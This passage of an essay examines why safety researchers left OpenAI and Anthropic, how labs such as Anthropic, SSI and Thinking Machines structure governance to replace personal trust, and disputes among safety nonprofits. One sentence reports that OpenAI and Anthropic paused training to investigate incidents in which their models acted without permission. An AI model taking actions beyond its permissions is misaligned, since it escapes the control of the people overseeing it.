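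OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. The next month it announced that the nonprofit would remain in control after all. The former employees may have influenced this decision, but OpenAI had also been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to block the plan.

### People who left without accusing anyone

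Some prominent departures are hard to attribute to lost trust. John Schulman, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research. He may have been polite about former colleagues, though he didn't need to defend them so specifically.

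Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 to be more independent and freer to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He argued that any frontier lab, even one that wanted to be responsible, would have to speed up if its competitors cut corners.

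### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on February 9, 2026. He warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the company, and said he might study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work but that he had not been its head of safety.

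In his letter, Sharma did not name any decision he objected to. He might have been describing Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development, which the company announced two weeks after the letter, or the ordinary compromises of a job he no longer wanted.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the rules it had announced, but worried that later ones would not, because the business was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". She didn't think advertising was immoral, but she thought ChatGPT could become very good at manipulating people because they tell it about their illnesses and relationships.

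OpenAI had said that it would label ads, keep them from influencing answers and not sell users' conversations to advertisers. Hitzig accused nobody of lying, but she doubted that the company would keep these promises once it depended on the revenue. Much of her objection would have disappeared if OpenAI could have guaranteed that it would always follow its advertising rules. She suggested independent oversight with real power over how the company uses people's data.

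### Coxon's complaint about Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left the AI industry in September 2026, aged 27, after three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. According to Nolan, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but felt they had to race anyway. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide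 on their own to build such dangerous systems.

Coxon objected to what Anthropic was doing, and he could have done so while believing everything its leaders said about their fears and intentions. Better audits or a more honest chief executive would not have satisfied him unless they also slowed the race. Dario Amodei had left OpenAI because he didn't trust its leaders, so he could respond by founding a lab whose leaders he did trust. Coxon had no reason to found another lab, since it would have faced the same competitive pressure.

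Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both supported much of Coxon's description, but their posts were not an official reply from Anthropic.

According to Nolan, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. They acknowledged that a powerful model can do more harm when it doesn't do what users intend. Both companies had also taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without permission. But OpenAI's pause evidently did not cover all training, since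 the company said it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. He thought that even holding AI progress to its current pace could be a win, but that companies that jointly agreed to restrain themselves could face antitrust lawsuits. He also doubted that politicians would act while nobody outside the labs could see what was happening inside them.

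Benton therefore joined METR. He wanted labs to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check whether they met minimum safety standards. METR would gain influence if labs had to accept such checks, but Benton gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies to work on them.

### Robinson's complaint about OpenAI

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

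Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. The method works well if each failure is small enough to learn from, but after a catastrophic failure there may be no chance to fix the safeguards.

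Robinson blamed recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wanted labs to copy the nuclear and aviation industries, which use several independent safeguards so that one person's error doesn't lead to disaster. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. Safeguards are hard to keep independent when the same hurried people build all of them, which may be why Robinson thought the problem was the culture.

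He took care not to accuse his former colleagues of bad faith. In a passage that Constantin quotes, he wrote that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". His essay came soon after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but TechCrunch, which covered his resignation, did not report a connection between the two.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that they did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it had shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model because the model failed the company's safety tests. This is good evidence that the tests can stop a release, but Robinson was objecting to a system in which the company finds out late, and from its own tests, whether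 a model is too dangerous to sell.

### What the stated reasons have in common

The table classifies ten departures by the main reason each person gave in public. Several people gave more than one reason, and Leike and Benton could each arguably fit in another category.

| Who left | Main stated reason | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly near AGI | Loss of confidence in leaders |
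| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Long dispute over priorities, with too little computing power for safety | Disagreement with policy |
| Schulman, OpenAI, 2024 | Wanted to focus on alignment and technical work | Other |
| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Other |
| Adler, OpenAI, 2024 | Thought the race to AGI was a reckless gamble | Disagreement with policy |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Found it hard to live by his values under pressure | Other |
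| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Expected OpenAI to override its own advertising rules | Loss of confidence in leaders |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Thought both labs were racing irresponsibly | Disagreement with policy |
| Benton, Anthropic, 2026 | Thought competition made labs neglect safety, and wanted to check them from outside | Disagreement with policy |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Thought trial and error was too dangerous | Disagreement with policy |

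Five of the ten mainly disagreed with policy, two had lost confidence in their leaders, and none gave a broken promise as the main reason. By contrast, the central complaints in the splits of 2020 and 2023 were about Altman's honesty. One likely explanation is that Amodei, Sutskever and Mira Murati dealt with Altman constantly and relied on promises he made to them personally. Most researchers have no such dealings with a chief executive, so they judge a lab by its priorities and pace.

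People may also understate their distrust. Calling a former employer's chief executive a liar is riskier than criticizing the company's strategy, because it could bring a lawsuit and make other employers nervous. Markov made his accusation about Altman only after leaving, in a court filing.

The table also leaves out everyone who left quietly. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated to Fortune that about 14 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI had left, and only a few of them had publicly explained why. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He is a critic of the company and his count is rough, but it shows how unrepresentative the public statements may be. People who leave for more money or to see their families have less reason to speak publicly than people with a dramatic complaint.

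### The argument over leaving

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, appealed to researchers at frontier labs to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) said that he had spent years telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He did not condemn those who stayed. His argument has roughly five premises:

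1. The labs are creating a risk of catastrophe that nobody should accept.
2. Safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough.
3. Fear that a less careful competitor will win does not justify racing.
4. Governments will not regulate AI sufficiently in time.
5. Safety-minded researchers could do more good elsewhere.

Many of those who stay, including Hubinger, already think the danger is grave. Bengio also wrote that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, but this gives a researcher little guidance on whether to leave. If the labs will carry on without her, some risk will remain whatever she does, so she needs to know whether leaving would raise or lower it.

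The evidence on whether safety work slows the labs is mixed. Marks's remark that senior employees are the most worried counts against staying, because it suggests that labs keep racing even when worried people hold senior jobs. Bengio thinks safety work sometimes conflicts with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. But OpenAI shelved a version of Astra because of safety tests its own employees ran. Bengio could be right that such work does not slow the race *enough*, even if the race would be considerably worse without it.

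The crux is the fear of a less careful competitor. Benton said his former colleagues face a dilemma: if they stop, less conscientious people may take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Bengio rejects the first half, both for American companies racing one another and for the United States racing China, arguing that none of them is prepared to build AI safely. This is a good reply to a researcher who claims that her lab would be safe, but not to one who claims only that it would be less dangerous than the others.

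Suppose a careless lab with no competitors has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a more careful lab with a 10 percent risk joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. But if the added competition makes both labs hurry and raises each one's risk by 5 percentage points, the overall risk returns to 20 percent, the same as if the careful lab had never joined. Both sides would need to estimate how much their own lab speeds up the others, and neither Bengio nor the researchers who stay have given an estimate.

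Pessimism about governments could be a reason to stay at a lab or to leave. If regulation isn't coming, restraint inside the labs matters more, which favors staying. But people who leave may make regulation more likely. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, helped by lab chief executives who called for a slowdown. Benton hopes independent checks will have a similar effect by letting the public see what the labs are doing.

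Whether researchers could do more good elsewhere depends largely on their jobs. Bengio conceded that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. A safety researcher who leaves may lose access to the models she most needs to study, and the lab may replace her with someone less worried. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his departure did not reduce safety research and may have slowed Anthropic slightly. The case for leaving is much stronger for people like Coxon than for people like Benton, although Bengio addressed his appeal to everyone who puts safety first.

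Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in persuading people to leave AI labs, but his advice is also more practical because he can offer some of them a job. Lab employees have a larger financial interest in believing they should stay.

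Hubinger and Marks are the best evidence that employees can stay and still speak out. Both publicly confirmed a resigning colleague's warnings while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which few employers would welcome. But in the statements that Nolan quoted, neither asked Anthropic to change a particular decision, and a warning about AI in general suits a company that presents itself as the most worried about safety. A senior employee publicly opposing the release of Anthropic's next model would be a harder test of the company's tolerance.

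They also spoke up in response to Coxon's resignation. Hirschman feared that exit would drain an organization of its critics, but here it prompted others to use their voice. Exit can probably have this effect only while worried people remain inside. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible, which is neither exit nor voice.

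A group that threatened to leave unless its lab met specific conditions might achieve more than the same people resigning one at a time. OpenAI's employees made such a threat in 2023, when they had a simple demand and an offer of jobs at Microsoft. Researchers worried about catastrophe would find it harder, because they disagree about what to demand, and if a competing lab hired them all, it would continue the AI race.

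## Rules meant to replace personal trust in new labs

If a researcher no longer believes her lab's leaders, she can look for a lab that has more honest leaders or one whose rules make it less dependent on its leaders' honesty. Founders of new labs have usually offered some of both.

Rules can replace trust by dividing power, so that nobody can break a promise alone. English kings often failed to repay their lenders until Parliament took control of the Crown's finances after the revolution of 1688. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this made the Crown's promises believable. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in the nine years after the revolution. The Crown was borrowing partly to fight an expensive war, but it still needed willing lenders.

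An organization can also bind its future self. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The plan worked only because the crew also ignored his orders to untie him. A lab can do something similar by giving a decision to outsiders it cannot easily dismiss.

A lab can also remove the reason for breaking its promise. A lab with nothing to sell has no launch date to meet, and a founder who plans to give away most of his shares has less to gain from a hasty launch.

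### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 but tried to keep control of what they might invent. The Economist reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale that would put any AGI DeepMind built under an ethics board. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more control. According to a May 2021 report by Parmy Olson in The Wall Street Journal, its founders wanted to turn it into a company without shareholders, a legal form that nonprofits sometimes use. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have kept funding the research and received an exclusive license to the results, but could not have used them for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind's leaders described the plan to their staff in 2017. In April 2021, Demis Hassabis told them the talks were over.

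The plan addressed the fear that had led to OpenAI's founding, that a single company would control AGI. Elon Musk had suspected Hassabis of wanting that control for himself. Hassabis's long effort to put legal limits on Google, DeepMind's owner, counts against this suspicion, although independence would also have given him more freedom.

The ethics board seems to have done very little. A person close to DeepMind told Olson that the board had never met, while other accounts describe a single meeting in 2015. Hassabis told staff that a panel made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work instead. DeepMind replied publicly that its partnership with Google had been extremely successful. Google had been covering DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

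Google also had reason to fear a subsidiary it paid for but could not control. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and were hard to remove. But Unilever got around the board by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream.

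DeepMind's founders negotiated most of this after selling the company, when they had little left to bargain with. Even if they had succeeded, the limits might not have lasted. In February 2025 Google dropped its own pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders, wrote their rules before they needed them. The weakest of these rules is the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

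Being a public benefit corporation mostly lets directors turn money down. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. They also have wide discretion over what counts as a benefit. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue them over how they use that discretion, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is endangering humanity cannot sue.

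The more unusual rule is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who own no Anthropic stock and elect some of the company's directors. The founders helped pick the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. His background fits the role because an independent central bank is probably the best-known example of a government limiting its own future decisions.

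The Trust gained its power over the board in stages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written when the details were still secret, gave 2027 as the date by which the Trust could elect a majority. By October 2026 the Trust already had the right to fill four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer. But one of those four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. If the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei would have decided the matter, though the Trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

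Many news reports state simply that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors. Ortutay's account of the rules for the listed company is more precise:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust alone |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the votes |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

The committee must also consent before the Trust can remove the seventh director, who may have the deciding vote. The founders cannot choose this person, but they can reject anyone likely to side against them. Gadinis pointed out that trustees who object to a decision cannot reverse it themselves. They can only replace directors, and perhaps not a majority of them.

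Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Trust has a more direct say when their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the danger anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve, as Rohan Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. This is a sensible check, because a lab in a race can use that argument to excuse almost anything.

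Critics also doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. Apart from Bernanke, they are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the original trustees, left in 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Trustees without technical training can ask whether the company followed its own rules, but they would have to rely on information from its staff to judge whether a model is dangerous, much as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

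OpenAI's nonprofit now has stronger formal rights than the Trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the business, and that its safety committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own tests. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to check, so they are less independent than Anthropic's trustees.

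### The founders' votes and shares

Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company each and 10 percent together, Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). At OpenAI in 2017, Musk had wanted to choose a majority of the board, and the other founders feared he would never give up that control. With nearly equal stakes, no Anthropic founder can outvote the other six or gain much more than they do from a risky decision. Their votes aren't fully equal, though, because Amodei also votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

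Before the listing, the founders also created a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. They own it jointly and can keep it even if they give away 98 percent of their other stock. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described this as a way to protect the founders from outside shareholders, and as the first time Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes.

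If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. This gives the founders a good reason to resolve their disagreements. But if they disagreed about safety on a matter that required a shareholder vote, investors would decide the outcome, and they probably have the least to gain from a delay. The share disappears if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days, which would leave the Trust with the most power in the company.

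Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their stake. After the listing, each stake was worth more than $20 billion, so each founder would still have at least $4 billion. The pledge therefore weakens the financial temptation without removing it, and someone who wants to give away a fortune may still want it to be large. Employees together held about $232 billion in stock. Business partners also add pressure, since Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

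### How the founders could remove the Trust

All seven founders can dissolve the Trust if a majority of voting shareholders agrees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could combine to neutralize the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for more testing. Mowshowitz also concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

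The need for unanimity gives each founder a veto. Suppose that under heavy commercial pressure each of the seven had an 80 percent chance of voting to dissolve the Trust, and that they decided independently. All seven would agree only about 21 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher, perhaps much higher, because founders who left OpenAI together, have worked together for years and own the same amount of stock would not decide independently. Still, founders of AI labs have fallen out often enough that requiring all seven to agree is a real obstacle.

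Making the company obey the Trust's rules is harder. Rohan Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. In a company worth more than $1 trillion, those votes would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but if the founders broke it, only the trustees would have much reason to sue.

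Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after it raised a record $81.3 billion. Amodei promised that day that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its models were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Nobody has reported the Trust overruling him or his managers on a safety decision. The trustees may have agreed with every decision, settled their objections in private, or never seriously tried to object.

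The company's earlier attempt to bind itself is discouraging. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, which *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could stop the company's next training run, calls "the mast it untied". It could do so because it had made the promise to itself, whereas dissolving the Trust would at least require other people's votes.

### Safe Superintelligence and the refusal to sell products

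When Safe Superintelligence (SSI) launched in June 2024, its founders said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. They argued that this would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. A month earlier, Jan Leike had complained that products were taking priority over safety at OpenAI.

Ilya Sutskever probably had reasons for founding SSI beyond his distrust of Sam Altman, whom he had accused of habitual lying. He testified in 2025 that he left OpenAI because he had a new vision that suited a new company, and he had little reason to hide his distrust in a deposition that was largely about it. If so, SSI's rule against products is partly a research strategy to keep a small team from being distracted, and Sutskever could drop it if his research required something else.

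In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said SSI might release something before it achieves superintelligence, because superintelligence could take longer than expected and because people may need to see powerful AI in use before they understand it. The second reason is also the main criticism of SSI's plan. A lab that releases nothing can't learn from users' experience, and outsiders can't test its models. David Robinson, who had criticized OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, might have preferred SSI's caution, but he also wanted several independent safeguards, and SSI has not described any.

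The rule also left SSI dependent on investors, who make money only if the company succeeds or is sold. Meta tried to buy SSI in the spring of 2025. Sutskever told Patel that he refused while his co-founder Daniel Gross in some sense accepted, and that Gross was the only person who left SSI for Meta. Gross's public farewell praised the company's prospects and described no dispute. Neither man accused the other of dishonesty or mentioned safety, so this looks like a disagreement about whether to sell, with a great deal of money involved.

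SSI stayed independent and still had no product when Nvidia invested in July 2026. This is modest evidence for the rule, since a company with customers and quarterly targets might have found Meta's offer harder to refuse. But the rule did not forbid a sale. SSI turned Meta down because Sutskever did not want to sell, and he became chief executive when Gross left.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati concentrated power at Thinking Machines Lab instead of dividing it. Press reports in 2025 described an arrangement that gave her one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined. She had seen OpenAI's directors dismiss Altman, appoint her and replace her within three days, and under this arrangement her own board could not remove her against her will. The rule protects the company from a similar upheaval, but it doesn't make Murati keep her promises, so employees and investors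 have to trust her more than they would trust an ordinary chief executive.

The first serious test came on January 14, 2026, when Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. Within about an hour, OpenAI said it was hiring him, along with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and a researcher, Sam Schoenholz.

The two companies explained Zoph's departure differently. A person close to Thinking Machines told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, a claim the magazine could not verify. Fidji Simo, then a senior OpenAI executive, told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. She also said OpenAI did not share Thinking Machines' concerns about him. Zoph has said that Thinking Machines dismissed him only after it learned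 he was leaving. Both companies had an interest in their version, because Thinking Machines was losing senior people and OpenAI was hiring them. Press accounts also describe an argument over the direction of Thinking Machines, so the split probably involved disagreement as well as distrust.

Murati's extra votes ensured that she would win any board dispute, but they could not stop her colleagues from leaving, which matters more in a company whose main asset is a few dozen researchers. OpenAI's directors had learned this in 2023, when they could legally fire Altman but could not make his staff stay.

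### Do the rules still depend on trusting the founders?

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that founders wrote them. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee a company like Anthropic was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The objection is stronger at SSI and Thinking Machines, where one founder can apparently change the rules or outvote everyone else.

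Defenders can reply that rules are useful if they deter betrayal and make it easier to see, even if they can't make it impossible. Amodei says he discovered Microsoft's power to block a merger with OpenAI by reading a contract just before it closed. A listed company, by contrast, has to tell the public when it changes its charter. Anthropic kept its trust agreement secret, which loops criticized, until it published the agreement in its stock-market filing in October 2026. Gadinis thinks this kind of openness could prove as powerful as the company's special voting rules. The founders could still abolish the Trust, but the public would know that they had done it and that all seven had agreed.

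Publicity deters a lab from loosening its safety rules only if someone is willing to punish the lab for it. Anthropic publicly dropped its pause pledge, and nine months later investors bought its shares in record amounts. Customers and investors may even reward a lab for loosening a rule. Employees are more likely to punish the lab, because some joined for the mission and rivals would hire them, though most now also own valuable stock.

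Publicity also does little if the trustees never object. If they became too comfortable with management, or left a board seat empty for months, the Trust could stop working without any vote or announcement to show it. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, and Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Such commentaries would be more convincing if they sometimes recorded disagreement with management.

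Rohan Sharma suggests a more practical check. He wants AI companies to specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, to record the reasons for any override before the release, and to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and about $800 billion in commitments for computing power. Those commitments will make any long pause painful. But with that much cash, Anthropic could probably survive a 90-day delay, so it would struggle to claim it had no choice if it released a model its trustees wanted to hold back.

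## Divisions among independent safety groups

Safety-minded people in nonprofits and online forums have also fallen out, even though these groups have no models to sell. They have argued about who should see dangerous research and whether Anthropic kept its word to its first backers.

### Why MIRI and Conjecture kept secrets

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its research private. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that results would stay inside the organization unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

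MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Soares could not tell in advance whether such an insight would also help people build more powerful AI, and he explained the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number in a calculation, makes errors easier to control but doesn't speed anything up, so MIRI could safely publish a result like that. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Publishing a result like that could speed up the technology MIRI feared.

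This worry had also begun to slow the research. Staff said they avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism.

Soares feared that other researchers would use MIRI's results to build better models, not that they would lie or break their word. The dispute was about whether faster progress was desirable. Many machine learning researchers said openly that they wanted more capable AI, so taking them at their word was a reason for secrecy. Soares also praised Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, as a top-tier researcher, and was willing to share results with groups that took security seriously enough.

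The policy required donors and recruits to trust MIRI, since they could no longer inspect most of its work. One researcher who joined a secret project there at 23 later said that doing so had put his own judgment at risk, though he thought MIRI had tried to limit the harm. By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had concluded that the new research program had largely failed, which outsiders also had to take on trust. In 2024 MIRI shifted its focus to policy and outreach, which it had to do mostly in public.

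Conjecture, a London startup that Connor Leahy and others founded in 2022 to work on alignment, worried about leaks from its own staff as well as about outsiders. According to Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 21 percent, compared with 77 percent for five people. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which is probably too pessimistic for colleagues who follow the same rules. Still, it explains why Conjecture wanted a written list of everyone who knew about each secret project.

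The company sorted its work into three levels:

- only the people on the list could know about secret projects;
- staff could share private projects with particular groups, such as Redwood Research; and
- anyone could know about public projects.

Conjecture required every member of a private project's team, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to agree before the project could be published. It would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior leaders, but it treated honest mistakes differently. The policy was mostly meant to prevent accidents, so it is weak evidence about anyone's character.

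Between organizations, the main penalty for leaking was a ruined reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough because the field was so small. The outsiders it was considering as reviewers included Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger. By late 2026 Hubinger worked at Anthropic and Christiano sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so the same panel would have had close ties to two competing labs. Agreeing on neutral reviewers would be much harder now.

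### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Regulators and investors can both use the data that Epoch AI publishes on AI models. When Epoch introduced itself in 2022 on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, a reader warned that getting more people excited about building bigger models could be counterproductive. The reader noted that The Economist had presented Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale".

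In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI models could learn to do people's jobs, and eventually to automate the whole economy. Mechanize called its potential market "absurdly large", noting that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Someone else thought the news nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable models.

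Betrayal requires a broken commitment, and it is hard to find one here. The founders of Mechanize had said publicly that they were not convinced by the usual arguments that AI would be catastrophic. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he had helped start the organization to gather evidence on AI risk and had become more skeptical of the risk as he learned more. He added that his staff's views varied. He supported faster AI development partly because it might improve his older relatives' health in their lifetimes. Elmore would not have been reassured even if she had believed all of this, so she and the founders disagreed on substance.

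Epoch's donors had a better reason to feel misled. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and in early 2023 Epoch was raising enough to last until September 2025. One forum commenter asked whether an organization whose views change over such a long period should offer to return what it hasn't spent. That seems reasonable if the donors were paying for a point of view, but less so if they were paying for data and forecasts, which they received. Another commenter said the founders had used Open Philanthropy's money to develop their startup, but when challenged he conceded that he could find only research on the effects of automation and no work on carrying it out.

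An earlier dispute at Epoch did concern candor. In January 2025, mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems. Besiroglu said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known. Prompt disclosure would have resolved most of this complaint, but not Elmore's objection to Mechanize.

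### A separation without a quarrel

METR also began inside another nonprofit, Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, built a team to test AI models. In September 2023 ARC announced that her team would become an independent organization, and the team took the name METR that December.

Neither group accused the other of anything. Christiano's group worked on mathematical theory, while Barnes's group needed engineers and access to the labs' unreleased models, so it made sense to manage them separately. Both continued their existing work, and METR later helped labs write their safety frameworks.

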